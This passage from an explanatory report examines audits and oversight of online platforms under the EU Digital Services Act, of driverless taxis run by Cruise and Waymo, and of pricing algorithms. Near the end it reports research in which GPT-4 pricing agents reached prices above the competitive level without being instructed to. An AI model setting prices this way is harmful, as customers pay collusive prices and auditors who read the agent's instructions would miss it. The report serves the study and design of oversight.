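No auditor can read every post or complaint, so auditors examine samples. The Commission's rules require them to minimise "detection risk", the risk of missing a fault that matters. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) found in *Doing Audits Right?* that EY described its sampling method in the most detail. When there were more than 250 cases, EY might test 25. If it found an exception, it tested at least 15 more.

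Suppose a platform receives 500,000 reports of illegal content a year and mishandles 5% of them. If an auditor picks 25 at random, the chance that all 25 were handled properly is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If they all were, the auditor would have no reason to test more. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

| Share of reports mishandled | Chance that a sample of 25 contains no error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
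|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

A low overall error rate can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 2% of the reports are in Slovak, and the platform mishandles half of those but no others. Its overall error rate is 1%, so a random sample of 25 reports has a 78% chance of including none of the mishandled ones. If the auditor instead samples 25 Slovak reports, that chance falls to about one in 34 million. Drawing a separate sample from each group is called stratified sampling, and Sekwenz and colleagues recommend a separate sample for each member state, analysed in that state's languages.

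Twenty-five cases may be enough to check a process that works the same way every time, such as sending an automatic receipt, but they are too few to check decisions that depend on language, context and the moderator on duty. Auditors can also sample from the wrong set of cases. For example, they cannot find wrongly removed posts by sampling only posts that are still online.

Recommendations are even harder to sample because there is no fixed set to draw from. Each user's feed depends on what that user has already watched, and it changes as they watch more. An auditor therefore has to sample users, countries and times of year as well as videos. An auditor who checks twenty-five recommendations to one account learns little about what the platform shows a 15-year-old in another country during an election.

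### X: a critical auditor and its replacement

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and FTI began its audit of the platform three months later. Unlike the auditors of other platforms under investigation, FTI gave conclusions on the duties the Commission was investigating. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk.

In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI wrote that X needed a full risk assessment for each of its recommender systems and that its measures had not effectively reduced systemic risks. FTI also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard and not assessing its risks. Under this policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI reported that X's concerns about commercial and legal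 privilege had reduced the evidence available in some areas.

X responded to some of the smaller criticisms, saying in its formal reply, the *TIUC DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024), that it was considering a new contact form for EU users. But it refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, according to Albert. X argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

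For the second round, X hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. Its report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 75 duties. BDO reached a positive conclusion on 51, some with comments, and gave no conclusion on the ten that the Commission was investigating. For the other 14, X reported that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, though it would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such user in ten months.

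BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten missing conclusions, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". In the same round, EY responded to the investigations of Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). All three breaches concerned duties on which BDO had given no conclusion.

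| Subject | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid blue checkmark that misleads users | Criticised X's controls against deceptive design; its summary does not mention the checkmark | No conclusion | Breach |
| Public repository of advertisements | Compliant, but hard to search | No conclusion | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data | Summary covers only X's readiness for official requests | No conclusion | Breach |
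| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |

FTI was more willing than other auditors to criticise its client, but it still missed faults. It wrote that X's repository contained the required details, including each advertisement's content and who paid for it. The Commission found these details missing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations*. The repository may have changed after the audit, or FTI may have looked at entries that happened to be complete.

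The breach over data access also weakened outside research as a check on X. The platform's terms of service and procedures obstructed researchers who wanted to study public posts. Those researchers might have found problems that neither auditor looked for.

The Act does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some EU audit rules require a change after a set period. X may have had ordinary reasons for the switch. But X could expect BDO to follow the industry guidance and leave out the most damaging subjects, and the Gujarat experiment gives reason to worry when an audited company chooses its own auditor. The Commission could have removed this advantage of switching by stating that auditors must give conclusions on duties under investigation. The Commission had not formally addressed the issue when Albert wrote in December 2025.

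### Meta and scam advertisements

The European Commission's announcement *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) sets out the case that Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to promote fake investments.

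The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it. It considers, for example, that Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that scammers set up to post advertisements in bulk. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, and the Commission can impose a fine only if it confirms its view.

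EY did not warn of this fault in its 2024 audits. It reached no conclusion on Facebook's or Instagram's main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the duties behind the Commission's finding. In 2025 neither service received an overall opinion. The Commission had opened its proceedings in April 2024, before the first audit period ended, so an auditor who followed the industry guidance would have avoided reaching a conclusion on these duties from the start.

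The Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Anyone who read them in order, including an auditor, could have noticed at least part of the problem without secret evidence and asked why Meta's measures were not working.

The Commission relied on public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. Its announcement does not mention the audits. These national regulators contributed evidence that the yearly audit could have supplied but did not. Even with their help, the Commission took more than two and a half years from opening proceedings to reach a preliminary finding.

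### Vague duties and a useful record

Auditors can fairly reply that they must confirm compliance with duties that nobody has defined precisely. The Act does not specify when a measure against disinformation is "effective", or how much evidence an auditor needs. BDO warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring compliance can produce materially different results. If an auditor sets its own strict standard, the platform can object, as X did, that the Commission might choose a different one.

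Most auditors therefore let the platform define the Act's terms. Under its contract with Meta, EY will not give opinions on legal interpretation. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. An auditor can confirm that Facebook follows this rule without assessing whether the threshold is too high.

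Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves, as lower courts do, even if they sometimes disagree with each other. Such disagreements would make audits harder to compare but would also show the Commission where platforms need guidance. The Commission's guidelines on minors suggest it can fill some of the gaps without settling every term in advance.

Still, even a cautious audit creates a record that regulators can use. Holznagel learned of Facebook's seven-violation threshold from EY's report, and the Commission can now challenge that threshold. X's refusal to act on FTI's recommendations is also public, so X would struggle to argue that it wasn't warned.

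Researchers can also compare the audits with other documents that the Act requires. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compares Instagram's reports with an EU database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions. For one period, Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations, while the database contained 12.6 million. For the next, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database contained 23.7 million. Some of the difference may be because the database uses the broader term "account restriction". Outsiders cannot tell which figures are right, but an auditor could find out by asking Meta for the underlying logs.

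## Driverless taxis in the United States: permits, incident reports and recalls

American regulators supervise driverless taxis mainly through permits before a service starts, incident reports while it runs, and recalls when a fault appears. None of these is a yearly audit like the one the EU requires of online platforms. In 2023 Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, failed to tell officials that one of its taxis had dragged a woman along a street. In 2025 and 2026 taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

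### Who can stop a driverless taxi in California

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run a paid driverless taxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where cars may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. After the DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed the commission's approval to open in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

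The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety across the country but does not license taxi services. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and dangerous incidents to find their causes.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Incident reports and further information | Driverless operation, by suspending or restricting a permit |
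| Public Utilities Commission | Data on passenger services | Passenger service |
| NHTSA | Crash reports, internal records and video, with fines for refusal | The use of a defective design, through a recall |
| NTSB | Evidence for an investigation | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| Cities, police and fire departments | A reply to a police notice, since July 2026 | Access to an area during an emergency |

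Local bodies had even less power in August 2023, when the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge fares around the clock throughout San Francisco. The city's fire chief had objected, citing more than 50 cases in which driverless cars got in firefighters' way. About a week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

The DMV gave local officials a larger role in April 2026. Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026) reports that companies must now answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and clear an area within two minutes of an order. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can send the company a notice, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices could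 give the DMV a record of violations that does not come from the companies. Cities still cannot refuse a service that the state has approved.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

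Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the collision, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video, while the DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped.

| Agency | What Cruise first told it | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Played a video, without mentioning the dragging | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
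| Public Utilities Commission | Gave an account that left out the dragging; sent the full video about two weeks later | Suspended passenger service; reached a $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA | Played a video and filed written crash reports that left out the dragging | Opened an investigation, which a recall of 950 cars followed; imposed a $1.5 million penalty |

The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and then obtained the complete video from Cruise. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision. If it had been the only overseer, it might still have believed that the car had stayed where it stopped. However, both agencies depended on Cruise's video, so their conversation would not have helped if Cruise had edited the footage before showing it to anyone.

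Cruise then commissioned two outside reviews. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what staff had told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause. Since Cruise chose and paid both, they score 2 on the 0-to-3 scale of independence. In its January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel nevertheless blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them, and gave internet trouble during the meetings as one reason some officials may have missed the end of the video.

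Federal prosecutors went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. By then the company had little to lose by being candid about 2023, and this was already partly true when it commissioned its lawyers' report. That report is therefore weak evidence of how candid a paid reviewer would be about a company whose troubles were not yet public.

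The fines and the settlement came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

### A school district's cameras

The Austin Independent School District in Texas has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras record vehicles that illegally pass a bus while it is stopped for children with its stop arm extended. The district uses the recordings to ticket drivers, and in the autumn of 2025 it sent some of those tickets to Waymo.

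By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one recording, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers described this in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), and demanded that the company keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it had fixed the problem.

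The school district's police chief told WSMV that Waymo had "respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Texas law prevented the city from banning the cars, so the district could issue more tickets or consider going to court. The district had the best independent evidence of the fault but almost no power to act on it, much like the Dutch Ombudsman in the childcare benefits affair.

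### The federal inquiry and the recall

NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 17 October, before the district wrote its letter. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no consumer complaints or manufacturer reports. The only incident listed came from a media report about a car in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

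Waymo had also been looking into the problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (Waymo, 2025) dates the first known event to the same day, 22 September, and states that the company's own monitoring identified it. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but the car had not hit anything.

Once the inquiry was open, NHTSA could ask for much more than the district's camera footage. On 24 November an official asked Waymo whether it would pause service and whether it planned a recall, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA then formally demanded video of each incident, internal tests, every relevant software change, and information on the role of the remote staff who advise the cars. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, capped at about $139 million for a related series of failures.

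Waymo announced a recall on 5 December because its cars could drive on after stopping for a school bus. According to the company's report, the cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that most cars received in mid-September changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company reported no collisions.

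Waymo had therefore already repaired the cars when it issued the recall. Nobody had to bring a car to a garage, since Waymo owned them all and could update them remotely. But the recall put the cause of the fault on the public record and committed the company to a specific remedy, and NHTSA could later investigate whether that remedy was adequate.

### Whether the software change worked

The district's figures suggest that the software update helped less than Waymo had hoped. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that it had updated the software. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have received the update yet. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars, but two or three more violations followed.

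By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations. Allowing for about three weeks of holidays, the rate of new violations was roughly one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. With so few incidents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that the recall dealt with only one cause. It covered cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early, but the district's head of transport told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the district had counted 19 violations.

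An incident on 12 January had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The worker's role was to help with situations that were difficult for the software, but the worker introduced an error that the November update could not have prevented. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

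In November 2025 Waymo announced that the German testing firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme and its safety case programme, which assembles the argument and evidence that its cars are safe enough. Waymo commissioned the audits, so they also score 2 for independence. Audits of such programmes mainly concern procedures, not whether a worker answers a particular question correctly. An auditor could test this more directly by showing remote staff recordings of stopped buses and counting their mistakes.

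The NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully fix the problem and expects the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

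On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the software update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

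NHTSA's finding may be less serious than it sounds. Waymo says the fault began about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly four times as many school weeks passed between the update and the new query. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period, the weekly rate could have fallen by 70% and most incidents would still have come after the update. However, most of the violations Austin had made public by January seem to have come before the update, so NHTSA may know of later incidents that the public does not. Outsiders cannot judge the remedy without the number of incidents in each period.

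### Incident reports as audits after release

Incident reports let regulators examine a system after its release, when it meets situations that nobody tested. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Each report answers set questions by a deadline, so officials can compare companies and look for patterns. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. (Some AI developers now have similar reporting duties, which a later section discusses.)

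The Cruise and school bus cases show two weaknesses of such reports. Cruise filed its reports but left out the most important fact. Waymo's early violations of a school bus safety law produced no crash reports because the cars did not crash. NHTSA could reduce the second weakness by also requiring companies to report serious traffic violations, though it would still depend on them to detect and disclose the violations. School bus cameras and police notices could show whether companies were leaving any out.

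California also publishes figures on test driving. Cars with testing permits covered more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). By October 2025, Waymo's national fleet was covering nine million miles in less than five weeks. The DMV report also describes incidents in which a safety driver took control. This measure is no longer available when the public starts to ride, because driverless taxis have no safety driver.

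### Waymo's safety record and fair comparisons

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that, during the school bus dispute, the company also cited 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians (about 92% fewer). Waymo's researchers, who have published their methods in a scientific journal, compare crashes during its driverless miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, and adjust the human figures for unreported crashes.

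A crash rate per mile depends on where the miles were driven. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive half their miles on each. Their average is 2.5. A taxi fleet that uses only city streets and has three injury crashes per million miles has a rate 20% above the human average, but 25% below the human rate on city streets. If the fleet later adds freeway trips, its overall rate will fall because crashes are rarer on freeways, even if it drives no more safely than before.

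The Austin figures have a similar problem, because they don't show how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses. The district had sent more than 6,700 tickets to all drivers since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of the total. If Waymo's cars accounted for 1% of all encounters with stopped buses, they passed illegally less than a third as often as the average driver. If they accounted for 0.1%, they did so nearly three times as often. NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing figure, the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus.

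Waymo's evidence is much stronger for injuries than for deaths, because deaths are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death (e^−1.2 = 0.30). That chance would fall to 5% at about 250 million miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Koopman argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough if a company's cars drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. Children at bus stops are one such group. Waymo's low injury rate is a strong reason to keep its taxis running in general, because some passengers would otherwise travel with more dangerous human drivers, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a limited pause in service around school buses.

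### Freeways, and whether divided authority helped

California acted much faster in a second case in which Waymo's correction failed. In May 2026 the company suspended freeway trips because its cars had entered closed construction zones, and a federal recall followed. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo was still developing a remedy. Waymo resumed the trips in late July after announcing software updates.

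On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

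The DMV took six days to act because it controlled the permit and didn't have to prove a design defect before using that power. In Austin, the district had the recordings but no authority over the cars. NHTSA took more than a year to move from its first inquiry to a formal review of the remedy. Divided authority probably slowed action there. A single agency with all these powers might have acted faster, but Cruise would have had to mislead only that agency in 2023.

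Divided oversight works best when each body has its own evidence and at least one can act on it quickly. In Texas in 2025, each body had its own evidence, but none could act on it quickly. California's DMV could act quickly in 2023 but depended on information from Cruise and another agency. The DMV's 2026 rules go some way towards meeting both conditions, since police can now supply evidence to an agency that can restrict a permit within days.

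Neither state had an independent check on whether a repair worked. Waymo announced software corrections before the later school bus violations and again before the November freeway incidents. The DMV will keep the freeway ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That is stricter than accepting an announcement, but the evidence will still come from Waymo. The DMV could have a second team repeat some of the company's tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The four-hour trial in Austin staged only a few encounters with parked buses and did not prevent later violations, which suggests that such a team would need to test many different situations.

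## Pricing algorithms: harm that an audit of one system can miss

Pricing software can do harm without a violation that a camera could record, such as a driverless taxi passing a stopped school bus. If most sellers in a market use such software, customers may pay more even though each program does what its owner asked, which is to find the most profitable price. An audit of one program may miss this harm because it comes from the interaction between programs.

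In an invented example, a town has two petrol stations. Each buys petrol at €1.60 a litre and sells 5,000 litres a day at €1.70, earning €500 a day. If one station cuts its price to €1.68 and the other takes a week to react, the first might sell 9,000 litres a day that week and earn €720 a day. If the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, both still sell 5,000 litres a day, and each earns only €400. A program that tries a few such cuts will soon go back to €1.70. Drivers then pay about as much as they would if the owners had agreed on prices, even though the owners have made no agreement.

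American law has difficulty with algorithmic collusion because courts now generally require evidence of an express agreement, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains. The Supreme Court has called tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by recognising their common interest, "not in itself unlawful". Prosecutors have a better chance when competitors all use one vendor, because each competitor has a contract with that vendor.

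### RealPage: one vendor with rivals' data

RealPage is the largest American provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. ProPublica drew attention to it in October 2022, and renters soon sued the company and about 50 large landlords. The Justice Department and several states filed their own suit in August 2024.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs used confidential records from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A landlord could therefore set rents using a competitor's current data without ever speaking to that competitor. The department also alleged that built-in rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

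An auditor who examined one landlord's use of RealPage's software might have found accurate forecasts and a manager who was free to reject each recommendation. An auditor of RealPage itself, which held most of the evidence in this case, could have asked where the data came from.

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The table lists the settlement's main restrictions.

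| Part of the software | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Only the owner's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local differences | Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state |
| Limits on price changes | The same for decreases as for increases |

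A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the US Justice Department can inspect documents and interview staff. RealPage pays no penalty under this settlement, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The department told the court that the deal fully resolves the problem, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

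The monitor checks whether RealPage follows these rules, not whether rents are competitive. Rents could stay high despite full compliance if landlords' programs responded to one another's advertised prices.

Renters obtained more money than the government did. In October 2026 a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, official settlement website). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. One landlord, LivCor, also agreed to pay $7 million to settle with nine states (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

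### Laws against shared pricing software

San Francisco banned rent-setting algorithms in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. New York's law is meant to stop landlords from using software that lets them fix rents. RealPage challenged the law, and a federal judge temporarily blocked part of it. The judge considered the company "marginally" likely to show that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider.

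Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) raise a different objection in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They study programs that learn from their own results and make full use of what they learn, and prove that in some games a broad class of these programs cannot avoid creating patterns that help them predict one another's behaviour. They conclude that a law against every implicit exchange of information would also forbid programs that compete properly. This is a good reason to draft such laws narrowly, but a much weaker argument against a ban on sharing confidential leases, whose terms a landlord's program could not have learned from its own results.

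### German petrol stations

Separate programs might also raise prices without sharing a vendor or using any confidential data. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a unit of the competition authority. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but outsiders did not know which ones had bought it.

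The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used the stations' behaviour to infer which ones had adopted pricing algorithms. They looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

A 2020 working paper reports that in areas with two petrol stations, the average margin did not change when only one station adopted a pricing algorithm, but rose by 28% when both did. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted, which suggests the programs needed time to learn. Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting. This counts against the innocent explanation that the software just judged demand better, because that would have helped those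 stations too.

Stations may also have bought software when they already expected higher profits, so the economists predicted each station's adoption from decisions made across its brand. They still had to guess which stations had adopted, and some guesses were probably wrong. But an auditor who examined the first adopter in a two-station town would have found no effect on margins. A year or two later, the auditor could have found the same program setting higher prices because of what the competitor had installed.

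### Laboratory results

Simulations can show how this happens, because the researcher knows each seller's costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, let two simple learning programs compete for a million rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times. In each round, a simulated buyer valued each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and bought whichever offered the better deal, or neither. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20. Each program estimated the profit from each of its 19 possible prices, usually charged the price with the highest estimate, and tried other prices 1% of the time.

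The table compares the most common outcome with the most profitable equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price.

| | Prices | Profits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable equilibrium | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.159 and 0.114 |
| Most common outcome | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.169 and 0.122 |

Prices were about 20% too high, and both sellers gained. These programs did not track their rival's prices, so they could not have learned to punish a price cut as in the petrol example. Prices rose because the programs' estimates were inaccurate. In an earlier experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, programs with a memory did seem to learn to punish price cuts. They responded with cuts of their own and then slowly returned to the high price. Other researchers dispute that such programs do this systematically.

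A million rounds of training is a long time for most businesses. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the long training earlier programs needed was a practical barrier, and that agents based on large language models avoid it. These agents can start from written instructions.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on large language models quickly reach prices and profits above the competitive level without being instructed to. In early versions of the experiment, two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Part of the reason was that the agents priced to avoid a price war. An auditor who read the instructions would have found no request to collude, and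 testing one agent without a competitor would not have shown the effect.

### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that does not require access to a program's code. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing each price it charged with another. This possible gain is called calibrated regret.

Suppose a shop sells a product that costs it 4. At a price of 10 it sells 20 units a day and earns (10 − 4) × 20 = 120. At 8 it would have sold 40 and earned (8 − 4) × 40 = 160. Its regret is 40 a day. In general,

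R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price on day t, c is the cost of a unit, xₜ(p) is the number of units the shop would sell that day at price p, and T is the number of days. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example "charge 8 whenever you charged 10". The auditor looks for the rule that would have earned the most.

A shop that competes should discover that a price of 8 is more profitable, so its average regret should shrink towards zero. Persistent regret means that the shop is either bad at setting prices or holding back from competing. The audit cannot distinguish the two, and the shop fails in both cases. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are available to everyone, and a seller can pass the audit regardless of what its competitors do.

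The auditor has to consider a replacement for each price separately. Suppose the shop can charge 6, 8 or 10, and half of its days are busy.

| Price | Busy day: units sold, profit | Quiet day: units sold, profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50, 100 | 30, 60 |
| 8 | 40, 160 | 4, 16 |
| 10 | 20, 120 | 0, 0 |

A shop charges 10 on busy days and 6 on quiet ones, and earns 90 a day on average. The best single price, 8, would have earned 88 a day, so the shop passes a test called best-in-hindsight regret, which compares its profit with that of the best fixed price. But if it had charged 8 whenever it charged 10, it would have averaged 110 a day. The difference of 20 a day is its calibrated regret, a stricter measure that reveals the overcharging on busy days.

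### The data an auditor needs

The auditor needs a log of each price the shop charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its program assigned to each possible price. The log does not have to include competitors' prices, because their effect already shows in the shop's sales.

The auditor also cannot observe what the shop would have sold at other prices on the same day, so they estimate it from days when the program chose those prices. Suppose the program randomly sets a price of 8 on 10% of days, and the shop sells 40 units each time. The auditor counts each of those days as 40 / 0.1 = 400 units and every other day as zero. Over 100 days, about ten of them at a price of 8, estimated average sales at that price are 10 × 400 / 100 = 40 units a day. This works only if the program sometimes tries other prices, so a seller may occasionally have to charge a price it thinks is wrong.

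Estimates of this kind are noisy. Hartline and colleagues show that the audit is reliable after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price, r the regret the auditor will tolerate, π the lowest probability with which the program chooses any price, and α the accepted risk of error. With three prices, each chosen at least 10% of the time, a tolerance of a tenth of the highest price and a 5% risk of error, T is about 1.3 million. A petrol station that reset its price ten times a day would need 350 years.

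The formula gives a cautious guarantee, so less data might be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best in online markets with very frequent sales. It would help little with apartments, which most tenants rent for a year at a time.

Their 2025 paper relaxes the original audit's requirement that the program give every price some chance in every round, because a seller may have ordinary reasons never to charge certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. In the refined audit, the auditor assumes the worst about prices the seller has not tried. If the shop sold 50 units at 6 on a busy day and never tried 8, the auditor assumes it would have sold 50 at 8 too, earning 200. The estimated regret on a busy day is then 80 instead of the true 40. A competitive seller can still pass, but only if its regret is low under this assumption. The shop therefore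 has a reason to try 8 and record the result.

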